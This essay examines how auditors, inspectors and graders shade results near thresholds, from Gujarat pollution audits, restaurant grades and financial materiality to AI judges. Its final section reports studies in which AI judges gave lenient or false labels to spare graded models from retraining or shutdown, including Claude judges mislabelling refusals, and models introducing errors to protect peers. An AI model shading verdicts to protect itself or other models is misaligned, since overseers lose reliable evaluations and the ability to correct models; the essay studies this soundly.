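| Share of readings, all pollutants | Ordinary system, auditors | Ordinary system, back-checks | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

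The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Auditors failed to report two-thirds of violations before the reform and about one in seven after it. Some clustering remained, with auditors still reporting twice as many readings just under the limit as the back-checks found.

About three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the factories that filed resembled the whole sample, the estimated fall in false compliance shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

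### Which change made the auditors more accurate?

The experiment did not measure how much each change contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks.

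The design can rule out that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the reformed group than at its other factories. This comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors improved because they were better off or knew researchers were watching, since either should have affected all of a firm's work.

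Auditors in the reformed group reported higher pollution than the ordinary group from the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the bonus was not needed for the reform to have an effect. When the bonus started, their readings rose abruptly by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the ordinary group. Duflo and colleagues think the bonus improved accuracy, but they point out that this comparison was not randomised.

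Other things changed along with the bonus at the start of the second year. The researchers showed each auditor how their formula scored the first year's readings, which may have made auditors more aware of how closely their work was being checked. They also allocated auditors afresh, and the number of firms working in the reformed group rose from 18 to 27. Any of these changes could explain part of the jump.

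The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked some factories under the ordinary system for comparison, though nobody had told auditors this could happen. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at their other factories in the ordinary group. Those factories still chose and paid their auditors, so the risk of a check may improve accuracy even without the rest of the package. Duflo and colleagues treat the result as tentative.

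### The worst polluters cut back

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. On average, readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction across air and water pollutants combined. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

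The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The factories that cut their pollution were mostly those furthest over the limit, which fits the way the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

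The serious penalties began well above the legal limit, yet the false readings clustered just below it. A factory at eleven times the limit would have had to spend a great deal to comply fully, but could reduce its risk of penalties by cutting its pollution to five times the limit, whereas an auditor inventing a reading could put it below the limit without spending anything.

### What Gujarat adopted

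Gujarat adopted part of the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a set fee. But as of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". Officials can find a missing page or an impossible value by reading a report, but they cannot tell whether anyone measured the 140 milligrams written on it.

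The experiment therefore can't show how well the present system works. Random assignment stops a factory from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the set fee removes the pressure on auditors to undercut each other. But a factory can still offer its assigned auditor a bribe, which is less likely to be discovered without back-checks.

National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require auditors to be assigned at random, and leave the audit fee to later guidelines. They allow the government to bar auditors who falsify data. However, they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's duties. If companies can arrange some audits themselves, they may still be able to reward leniency.

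### Restaurant grades in New York City

Restaurant inspectors in New York City work for the city, so restaurants neither choose nor pay them. An inspector adds up points for violations by type and severity. A total of 13 or less earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and anything higher a C. Restaurants have had to display the letter since 2010. An A also spares a restaurant any food safety fines, as a restaurant-industry critic of the system explained in Food Safety News (2013). A single point can therefore lose an owner both customers and money.

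Restaurant inspection scores bunch on the passing side. The food-safety site barfblog reports a count by Ben Wellington, who teaches city planning at the Pratt Institute, in which three times as many restaurants scored 13 as 14. In an earlier count quoted by the Bridge and Tunnel Club blog, 1,012 restaurants scored 12 and 721 scored 13, with a sharp drop after that. The many 12s make sense because most violations add several points, so an inspector who omits one from a 17-point total may end up a little below 13.

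Restaurants' own efforts are a poor explanation for the break, because inspectors arrive unannounced and an owner can't clean a kitchen to precisely 13 points, just as a teacher couldn't coach a child to exactly 32 in the phonics check. Grading does seem to have improved hygiene eventually. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* finds that it affected inspection scores, after an adjustment period in which scores on first inspections got slightly worse.

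The city's procedures could produce part of the break even if every inspector were strict. A restaurant that misses an A on its first inspection gets a second one, often within a month, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *Understanding NYC’s Restaurant Grading System*. As with the second marking of Regents papers that narrowly failed, only those that fall short are re-checked, but a restaurant can fix its kitchen in between. Counting only each restaurant's latest score would leave out many of the 14s.

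Restaurants can also contest their scores. Silver, Rothbart and Bae (2021) studied these disputes using 222,527 inspection records, and they describe an easily accessible system for resolving them. If a hearing officer dismisses one violation, a 14 can become an A without any leniency from the inspector. An analyst would need the inspectors' original scores from first inspections to isolate what inspectors do.

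Los Angeles County provides better evidence of leniency, because its inspectors can record certain violations as either a larger or a smaller deduction. When that choice could decide a restaurant's letter grade, the restaurant was 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, even compared with restaurants that were cleaner overall. This held for all eleven types of violation examined. If the pattern arose because careful owners commit milder violations, the cleaner restaurants should have got the smaller deduction more often.

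Owners may still have influenced the scores. Makofske notes that a firm that cannot change its own score may be able to persuade the inspector to change it. The Los Angeles figures do not show whether inspectors gave way to pleading owners or decided on their own to be lenient. Restaurants in both cities did not choose or pay the inspector, so that kind of independence evidently does not prevent bunching by itself.

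New York could apply the Los Angeles test to its own records, since its points also depend on how severe the inspector judges a violation to be. It could also run back-checks by sending a second inspector unannounced to a random sample of restaurants a few days after the first. As with blind re-marking, it would be a sign of leniency if scores of 12 or 13 worsened more on the second visit than scores of 8 or 9.

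## Company auditors, sampling and the materiality threshold

Accountants who audit companies set their own threshold before they start testing, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors worked to limits set by the government. The accountants decide how large an error would have to be to mislead people who rely on the accounts, and call an error of that size material. If the company refuses to correct a material error, they cannot give the accounts a clean report. Companies generally choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

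The US Securities and Exchange Commission treats a matter as material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important". Auditors therefore have to predict what other people will find important, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (2023) points out. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, or $1m for a company earning $20m. Auditors usually set a lower threshold for each balance they sample, called the tolerable misstatement, because small errors in different parts of the accounts can add up to a material one.

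### From a sample to the whole balance

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10m. The auditor's threshold for this balance is $200,000. The auditor checks invoices worth $1m and finds that the recorded amounts are $30,000 too high. Since the sample covers a tenth of the balance, the best estimate is that the whole balance is $300,000 too high. Auditors call this calculation projection. The US and UK audit regulators both require it, in the PCAOB's *AS 2315* and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) respectively.

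The projected error is above the threshold, so the auditor has no sound basis for accepting the balance. They can test more invoices, or ask the company to look for similar errors and correct them. But if the auditor decides that the error was isolated, they record only $30,000 and pass the accounts.

A projected error just under the threshold is nearly as bad as one just over it, because the sample may have missed some errors. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor with a threshold of $50,000 can be fairly comfortable with a projected error of $10,000, but not with one close to $50,000.

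The result can also depend on how the auditor projects the sample error. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large firms and found two common methods. The ratio method scales up the error by value, which gives the $300,000 above. The difference method multiplies the average error per invoice by the number of invoices. If the auditor sampled 100 of 500 invoices, the average error is $300 and the projection is $150,000, which is below the threshold. The methods give different results here because the sampled invoices are smaller than average. One of the six firms uses both methods and takes the larger figure, which prevents its auditors from picking whichever method lets the accounts pass.

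### Why auditors leave errors out of the projection

*An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors* (Elder and Allen, 1998) examined errors in inventory and in money owed by customers, using working papers from audits by three large firms. The auditors often failed to project the errors they found. The most common reason they wrote down was that the error was immaterial, and most of the errors were small compared with the materiality threshold.

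This is a poor reason not to project. The $30,000 error in the example is only 15% of the $200,000 threshold, but the relevant figure is the projected error of $300,000. Some auditors may not understand this. One firm's sampling expert told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes leave out a small error without realising it could be material once projected. Another said that most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand.

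Elder and Allen suggest that auditors used a different argument for large errors, called containment, in which they claimed that the error affected only one part of the balance. This fits with auditors wanting to stay under the threshold, because a large error is hard to dismiss as immaterial. But auditors also have good reason to investigate a large error more thoroughly, and may then find evidence that it really was confined to one place.

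An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every auditor the same $30,000 error but telling half of them that the threshold is $200,000 and the other half that it is $400,000. The projected error of $300,000 exceeds only the lower threshold. If auditors given the lower threshold called the error isolated more often, the threshold would be the cause. Working papers don't allow this comparison, because auditors with different thresholds also have different clients. Elder and Allen's results therefore show that auditors often did not project errors, but not how often the threshold was the reason.

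Other experiments have tested what else affects the decision. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions to Isolate* (1997), 141 auditors from five of the six largest firms chose whether to project or isolate each of six errors. Auditors were more likely to project if they had more experience of the task or if their firms had more structured methods. But their decisions were unrelated to control risk, the risk that the company's own checks would miss an error. This is odd if they were asking whether the error had happened elsewhere, since weak checks make that more likely. In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003), 78 auditors each completed four cases and tended to project systematic errors.

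Auditors seem to have improved since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the regulation of US audits. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, studied 160 uses of sampling at one large firm. Compared with earlier research, they found larger samples, fewer and smaller errors in the accounts, and better evaluation of the errors auditors found. This is reassuring about most samples, but when errors are rare, few projections come near the threshold, so auditors may look more accurate partly because they seldom have to judge close cases.

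Firms' policies still differed widely in 2015. One of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed prohibited its auditors from isolating errors. Another reported that its auditors isolated errors less than half of the time when they sampled a balance, and that they did not need to consult anyone outside the team to do so.

### Can an error really be isolated?

Under the FRC's standard, auditors may leave an error out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances". They must do further work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error does not represent others in the balance. They must still count the error itself if the company leaves it uncorrected.

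Suppose the $30,000 error came from a temporary clerk who used an old price list for one week. The company's explanation alone would not justify isolating the error. The auditor should get a list of every invoice the clerk entered, check them all, and use the system's records to confirm that nobody else used the old prices. If these invoices are $42,000 too high in total, the auditor can record that amount and project any remaining errors in the sample to the rest of the balance.

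But even if the auditor finds the cause and checks everything it affected, there may be other errors with other causes. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo made a related objection in 1986, using a model of drawing balls from an urn. *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency on Projection of Sample* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994) reports that Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued that isolating sample errors violates auditing standards, and speculated that the details of an error make it seem unique. Someone who draws a red ball from an urn is unlikely to assume it was the only one, but an auditor who hears about the clerk and the old price list may well think that nothing similar happened elsewhere.

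Suppose the balance contains ten errors, each overstating it by $30,000 and each with a different one-time cause. If every invoice has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, the auditor will find one of these errors on average. The auditor can investigate it and correctly conclude that its cause affected nothing else, yet the balance is still $300,000 too high.

The main statistical argument for isolation is that projection can greatly exaggerate a rare error. If the balance's only error is $30,000, an auditor who finds it will project $300,000. The table compares an auditor who projects every error with one who isolates every error, both using a threshold of $200,000.

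| Errors of $30,000 in the balance | True total | Chance of exceeding the threshold if the auditor projects | Chance if the auditor isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | $150,000 | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | $300,000 | 65% | Almost 0% |

In the first two rows the accounts are acceptable, and the auditor who projects sometimes raises a false alarm. In the last row the accounts are unacceptable, and the auditor who isolates almost never notices. A false alarm usually leads only to further testing, which should show that the balance is acceptable. A missed error is more serious because nobody has a reason to look again. Auditors should therefore normally project, and an auditor who wants to isolate an error should also test a fresh random sample from the rest of the balance for errors with other causes.

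### How many items to test

Auditors can also avoid a failing result by testing less. Large firms often use monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor picks individual dollars at random and examines the invoices that contain them. If a balance of B dollars contains T wrong dollars, the chance that n random picks miss all of them is approximately

(1 − T/B)ⁿ

The auditor sets T at the threshold and chooses n so that this chance is no higher than the risk they are willing to accept. The PCAOB gives a formula that some auditors use to work out that risk:

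acceptable risk = overall audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error)

Inherent risk is how prone the balance is to error before any checks. If the overall audit risk is 5% and the auditor puts all three risks in the brackets at 100%, the acceptable risk for the sample is 5%. If the auditor instead puts control risk at 50% and the risk that other tests miss the error at 30%, the acceptable risk rises to 33%. The table shows how this changes the sample for the $10m balance.

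| Threshold | Acceptable risk | Dollars picked | Chance of finding nothing if $300,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5% | 149 | 1% |
| $200,000 | 33% | 55 | 19% |
| $400,000 | 5% | 74 | 10% |
| $400,000 | 33% | 27 | 44% |

A smaller sample is reasonable if the company's checks really are good. But Elder and others reviewed the research and found that auditors may underestimate risks to test less, although some of the evidence predates current standards. Auditors may do this just to save time, so it counts as a sampling shift only if they are also trying to avoid a result above the threshold. Doubling the threshold to $400,000 roughly halves the sample and makes an error of $300,000 acceptable.

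Auditors can also change the result by testing more cases after a failure. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that auditors who find that a company's control failed in some of the sampled cases can double the sample and accept the control if they find no more failures. Only failing results are re-checked, as with the near misses in New York's Regents exams. If a control fails 10% of the time, an auditor who tests 22 cases has about a 10% chance of finding no failures. If the auditor always responds to failures by testing another 22 cases, and accepts the control when those are clean, the chance of accepting it rises to nearly 19%. An expert at another firm said that its auditors typically do not expand the sample, because they would probably find more failures.

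Auditors also have good reasons to let the threshold determine how much they check. If documents for some sampled items are missing, the PCAOB lets auditors leave those items unexamined when the balance would be acceptable even if all of them were wrong. Otherwise, auditors should consider other ways to test them. The rule saves work without making it easier for a balance to pass.

### Corrections that would cause a missed forecast

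Auditors also know about thresholds that other people set, such as analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is about to report a profit of $100m, or $1.00 a share, exactly as analysts forecast. The auditor finds that the profit is $1m too high. The error is only 1% of profit, so it looks immaterial by size, but correcting it would reduce earnings to 99 cents a share, below the forecast.

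In *Does Mandated Audit Communication Reduce Opportunistic Corrections to Manage Earnings to Forecasts?*, Libby and Kinney (2000) describe two experiments with audit managers from the Big 5, then the five largest accounting firms. The managers learned the analysts' earnings forecast and that the auditor had found an overstatement too small to be material by the usual numerical test. They then estimated the earnings the company would finally report. They thought a correction was less likely if it would make the company miss the forecast.

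This held even for errors that could be measured objectively, so it does not depend on auditors giving uncertain estimates the benefit of the doubt. But the managers were estimating the outcome of an audit, which also depends on how hard the company resists corrections. Their answers may partly reflect experience of clients who refuse to correct small errors, rather than their own willingness to let them stand.

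Libby and Kinney also tested a new US standard, SAS 89, which required management to confirm that uncorrected errors were immaterial and auditors to report those errors to the board's audit committee. The managers did not expect the standard to lead to more corrections when correcting an error would mean missing a forecast, possibly because everyone could still describe a $1m error as immaterial. Under the SEC's definition, though, such an error might well be material, since a reasonable investor could easily care whether the company had met its forecast.

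Auditors may also waive errors that are material by size. Braun (2001), in *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements*, cites research from 1997 in which auditors waived about half of material errors. That research predates Sarbanes-Oxley, so the share may be different now.

In a more recent experiment, Messier and Schmidt (2018) found that client pressure affected whether auditors required corrections when a bonus was at stake. More experienced auditors were more likely to require full correction of the errors when there was no pressure, but more likely to waive them when there was. Experience may make auditors better at recognising errors that need correcting, but also better at finding reasons to keep a client happy.

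### When the auditor chooses the threshold

An auditor may be able to set a higher materiality threshold so that an error falls below it, whereas a teacher who wants to pass a script on 49 has to find another mark. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, used PCAOB data to study the thresholds that auditors actually chose. These were related to income, revenue and assets, rather than simply set by a rule such as 5% of pre-tax income. The relative importance of each measure varied with company characteristics such as financial performance.

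This flexibility is often necessary. Suppose a company has revenue of $500m but earns only $2m before tax in a bad year. A threshold of 5% of profit would be $100,000, which is tiny for a company of that size. A threshold of 0.5% of revenue would be $2.5m, more than its entire profit. An auditor can reasonably justify either measure, although the second threshold is 25 times the first.

According to CII, a US association of institutional investors, Choudhary and colleagues also found that accounts tended to be less reliable when thresholds were higher. High thresholds could have this effect if they led auditors to test less and let larger errors stand. But companies with messy records might also have characteristics that lead auditors to choose high thresholds, so the correlation does not prove that the thresholds made the accounts less reliable.

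It also does not show that auditors chose high thresholds to pass particular accounts. They normally set the threshold before testing, when they know the company and last year's errors but not this year's. A regulator with access to working papers could look for audits where the auditor raised the threshold after finding errors. If the increases were often just large enough to cover the projected error, it would be hard to argue that the auditors were only reconsidering what investors would find important.

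## AI judges told what a low score will cause

An AI judge can grade the same response twice, each time from scratch, so researchers can compare its scores with and without a notice about what a low score will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this with three AI judges in *Context Over Content* and concluded that judges become more lenient when their scores have consequences for the model they are grading. The judges did become slightly more lenient on some kinds of response, but it is much less clear that the consequences were the reason.

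### The same responses under four prompts

Gupta and colleagues gave the judges 1,520 responses to grade. Most came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and the rest from MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions. The responses were divided equally among correct answers, subtly flawed answers, refusals and "jailbroken" answers, which are openly harmful.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all open-weight models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1-32B is smaller than the other two and writes out its reasoning before answering. The judges had to mark each response safe or unsafe, with a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

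Only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the task) varied. The neutral version was a single sentence telling the judge that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a notice headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". According to one, models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained. According to another, they would be permanently decommissioned. According to the third, models with consistently high safety scores would be released to millions of users. Three judges graded every response under all four prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts.

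The judges learned from the notices that low scores would lead to retraining, but not what counted as a low score or how many it would take. A judge therefore could not tell whether a particular verdict would matter. Like an exam marker who doesn't know the pass mark, a judge who wanted to help could only be more lenient in general.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect as a verdict shift, the change in the share of responses marked unsafe:

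ΔV = (100 ÷ N) × Σ(vᵢ with the notice − vᵢ without it)

Here N is the number of responses, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge marks response i unsafe and 0 if it marks it safe. For example, Qwen marked 58 of the 150 subtly flawed HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 49 after the retraining notice, a verdict shift of −6 percentage points. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. The judges graded the same responses each time, so differences between responses cannot explain the shift.

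### Which verdicts changed

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts between −2.2 and −3.5 points for every combination of judge and notice. The largest shift they highlight is −9.8 points, when the deployment notice reduced the share of subtly flawed HarmBench answers that DeepSeek-R1 marked unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. In their discussion, they attribute this drop to the decommissioning notice, but their tables show that the decommissioning notice changed that share by only 2.3 points.

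The averages also don't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The averages are supposed to cover both HarmBench and WildGuard, but the Qwen figures cover only HarmBench. Averaging the appendix results for both benchmarks gives shifts between −0.3 and −2.6 points, with an overall mean of about −1.6.

The next table averages the appendix results over the judges and notices. The MT-Bench column leaves out DeepSeek-R1, whose results there are each based on only about ten responses.

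| Type of response | HarmBench | WildGuard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Subtly flawed | −5.9 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| Jailbroken | −2.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

Judgments of the subtly flawed answers shifted most on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with a small change in the criterion, which should mostly affect responses that were already close to it. One of these answers accurately explains that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic vapour, and that the reaction is faster at higher concentrations, but leaves out the safety advice. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is unsafe. Gupta and colleagues describe the drop from 33.1% to 23.3% as a 30% fall in the detection of unsafe content, but that is accurate only if all 150 answers were unsafe.

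Some of the leniency corrected mistakes. Qwen marked 10% of the correct HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 7.3% with any of the notices.

The MT-Bench results suggest that the judges were unsure what "unsafe" meant. The neutral prompt did not define the word, and with that prompt Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 called 65% to 74% of the flawed answers to ordinary questions unsafe, along with 55% to 77% of the refusals. They seem to have used the word for any bad answer. All three notices mention safety, so they may have led the judges to take the question more literally and stop calling harmless mistakes unsafe. In that case, the apparent leniency would be better grading. This explanation doesn't account for the harsher verdicts on refusals, which are just as harmless.

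### How consistent was the leniency?

To show that the leniency was consistent, Gupta and colleagues took 72 results, one for each combination of judge, notice, type of response and safety benchmark. They count 58 as lenient and calculate that chance would produce so many less than once in a thousand times. But their count includes results that did not change. The appendix shows 46 results in which the judge became more lenient, 16 in which it became stricter and 10 in which nothing changed. The lenient and unchanged results together total 56, not 58. Six of the unchanged results are for refusals that Qwen never marked unsafe under any prompt, so it had no room to become more lenient.

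| Judge | Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 9 | 3 | 0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 5 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 11 | 0 | 1 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 5 | 0 | 7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 10 | 0 | 2 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1.6 |

The results behind the 46 to 16 split are not independent, though the split would still be very unlikely by chance if they were. The three judges graded the same responses, and each judge's verdicts after the three notices were compared with the same set of neutral verdicts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, marked one of 150 HarmBench refusals as unsafe under the neutral prompt and none after any of the notices, so that one neutral verdict produced three of the 46 lenient results.

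Averaging over the three notices leaves 24 comparisons, each with its own neutral verdicts as a baseline. The judge became more lenient in 17, became stricter in 5, and didn't change in 2. Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided less than 1% of the time, though the comparisons aren't fully independent because the judges scored the same responses. The notices probably made these judges more lenient, but mostly on HarmBench, which accounts for 11 of the 17. On WildGuard, six comparisons moved towards leniency and five towards strictness. The deployment notice, which produced DeepSeek-R1's 9.8-point drop on HarmBench, made the same judge stricter on all four types of WildGuard response.

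DeepSeek-R1's results are also noisier than the others because it ran with some randomness in its answers. Some of its verdicts would have changed if it had graded everything twice under the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues do not report such a repeat, which would have shown how much the verdicts shift when the prompt stays the same. Their appendix covers only 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts that DeepSeek-R1 should have given after the notices, although they say they obtained a usable verdict every time.

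The paper reports significance tests for the five individual results it describes as having the largest shifts. All five were statistically significant and showed leniency. But the list leaves out DeepSeek-V3's shift of 11.3 points towards strictness on MT-Bench refusals, which was larger than four of the five.

### Did the judges react to the consequences or to the notice?

The neutral prompt had no notice, so the judges may have been reacting to an urgent message about safety rather than to the consequence it described. A fairer comparison would have used a notice of the same length and tone that mentioned no consequence, such as one saying that the evaluation was part of a routine safety archive. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) includes a similar intermediate step, in which judges were told that a response was a revision but were not given its earlier score, as they were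 in another condition.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, presumably because passing an unsafe model would expose millions of people to it. Judges became more lenient instead, which the researchers call a paradox. They suggest that training on human preferences has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. If so, judges would be about as lenient whichever serious consequence they were told about.

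But the result makes sense if the judge favours the model it is grading. In all three notices, a "safe" verdict helps that model by sparing it retraining or shutdown, or by earning it a wider release. A notice under which high scores led to decommissioning would have separated the two explanations, because a judge protecting the model would then grade more strictly.

The size of the shifts counts somewhat against the idea that the judges were protecting the model. Gupta and colleagues predicted that decommissioning, a permanent shutdown, would produce more leniency than retraining, which the model survives. Averaged over the judges and both safety benchmarks, the shifts in the appendix are −2.2 points for retraining, −1.3 for decommissioning and −1.2 for deployment. But the notices differ in other ways. Only the decommissioning notice calls the evaluation a "critical safety audit", which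 might encourage caution.

Length alone is an unlikely cause. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for AI judges and found that longer, more detailed prompts nearly always made them stricter. The judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the most basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy stayed high across the designs. The comparison is loose because those prompts gave more guidance on how to judge and Gupta's notices did not. Still, it shows that wording can change an AI judge's severity far more than the notices did, without any mention of consequences.

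Gupta's notices may have had more effect because they were statements of fact in the system prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested AI judges that examine the work of AI agents, found that misleading cues had the most influence in the system prompt or in a final message from the user. Cues that asserted something as fact also influenced judges much more than cues that only asked them to check for it. But these cues were about the quality of the work, and those asserting failure usually changed more correct verdicts than those asserting success. Adding a remark to an AI judge's instructions therefore does not always make it more lenient.

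### What the judge's reasoning can show

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They looked for terms such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", and report no matches in 4,560 pieces of reasoning. They conclude that the notices influenced the judge before it began to reason, and that people could not detect this by reading the reasoning.

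The lack of any matches is odd because the search list also includes "consequence", "production" and "permanently", ordinary words that a judge might well use about a recipe for a drug or an injury from chlorine gas. Finding none of them in thousands of texts about harmful requests may mean that the search was not working, or that it was never given the reasoning. Running the search on reasoning known to mention the consequences would have settled this, but Gupta and colleagues report no such test.

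Even a working search would miss a judge that wrote "I don't want this model to be taken offline". *Lie to Me* (2026), which studied whether models admit to using hints planted in a question, used this method more carefully. It first checked its search phrases against reasoning from questions without hints. When the search found nothing in a model's reasoning, three AI judges read that reasoning and voted on whether it acknowledged the hint.

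The measured rate of acknowledgment depends considerably on the method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. The model acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases according to a keyword search, 82.6% according to a search backed up by AI judges, and 69.7% according to a separate AI judge with a stricter standard. All three rates are far above zero, but a planted hint about the answer is more obviously worth mentioning than a notice about what happens to another model.

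AI judges often don't mention what influences them, so Gupta's finding is plausible. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges comparing two answers tended to prefer one labelled as written in 2025 to one labelled as written in 1950, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that open-weight judges occasionally mentioned such cues and that closed models did so less often. It would therefore be only slightly unusual for an open-weight judge like DeepSeek-R1 never to mention what influenced it.

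Most of the 4,560 pieces of reasoning can't reveal hidden influence, because the verdict was probably the same as it would have been without the notice. For the few responses whose verdict changed, someone could compare the judge's reasoning with and without the notice, to see whether the notice led it to overlook a danger it had otherwise pointed out, or to recognize the danger but excuse it. If the reasoning was otherwise identical, that would be better evidence that the influence left no trace.

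### Newer judges and a reversed consequence

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Gupta's experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The closest test is in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It includes the reversed consequence that Gupta's experiment lacked, and its effects are far larger.

The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused an instruction on ethical grounds. In ten it refused to help with experiments meant to distress AI models, and in the other eight with mass surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. It had not, so the correct label was "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

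In the standard version, judges learned that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, they learned that transcripts labelled compliant would be used this way. The two notices were otherwise identical, so length and urgency could not explain a difference in verdicts. In a third version, judges still learned that they were part of a training pipeline, but the notice left out the consequence. Each percentage below is based on 90 verdicts.

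Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the standard version, 27.8% with no stated consequence and 16.7% in the reversed version. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 74.4%, 18.9% and 3.3%. The judges seem to have chosen the label whose consequence they preferred. Having something at stake doesn't by itself explain their leniency, because they became stricter when a "non-compliant" label would protect the refusals.

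The judges often mentioned the consequence in their reasoning. In one case, Mythos Preview acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", then chose "compliant" because the true label would teach future models not to refuse. A keyword search would easily have caught this. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often the judges mentioned the consequence, and they saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the judges may have been less open in other cases.

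Models from other developers were much less affected in the standard version. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong labels in 1.1% of verdicts, GPT-5.5 in 11.1%, DeepSeek V4 in 12.2% and Kimi K2.6 in 14.4%. This doesn't show that they are more reliable judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about and did not search equally hard for issues that might sway the others. The judges were also grading a Claude model, and each Claude judge learned that the labels would be used in Anthropic's own training. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 treated the result as a change to its own future behaviour, a stake that Gupta's judges did not have.

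The 18 transcripts are a small, deliberately chosen sample. A few are arguable because the model raised its concern with the right person or followed a later instruction, which could count as compliance. But that ambiguity can't explain why the same judges changed their labels when only the consequence was reversed.

A similar pattern appeared when the judge had run the test itself. Lynch and colleagues had AI auditors take another model through a simulated scenario and then label its behaviour. When a "non-compliant" label would lead to training that removed the refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the auditors gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

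Some evidence also suggests that AI models protect one another outside simple grading tasks. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested sometimes acted to protect themselves or another model, including by deliberately introducing errors. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the risk that an AI manager will inflate a performance review to prevent a shutdown. These scenarios are a less direct test of how consequences affect a verdict, because the models could take many other actions, such as disabling the shutdown process.

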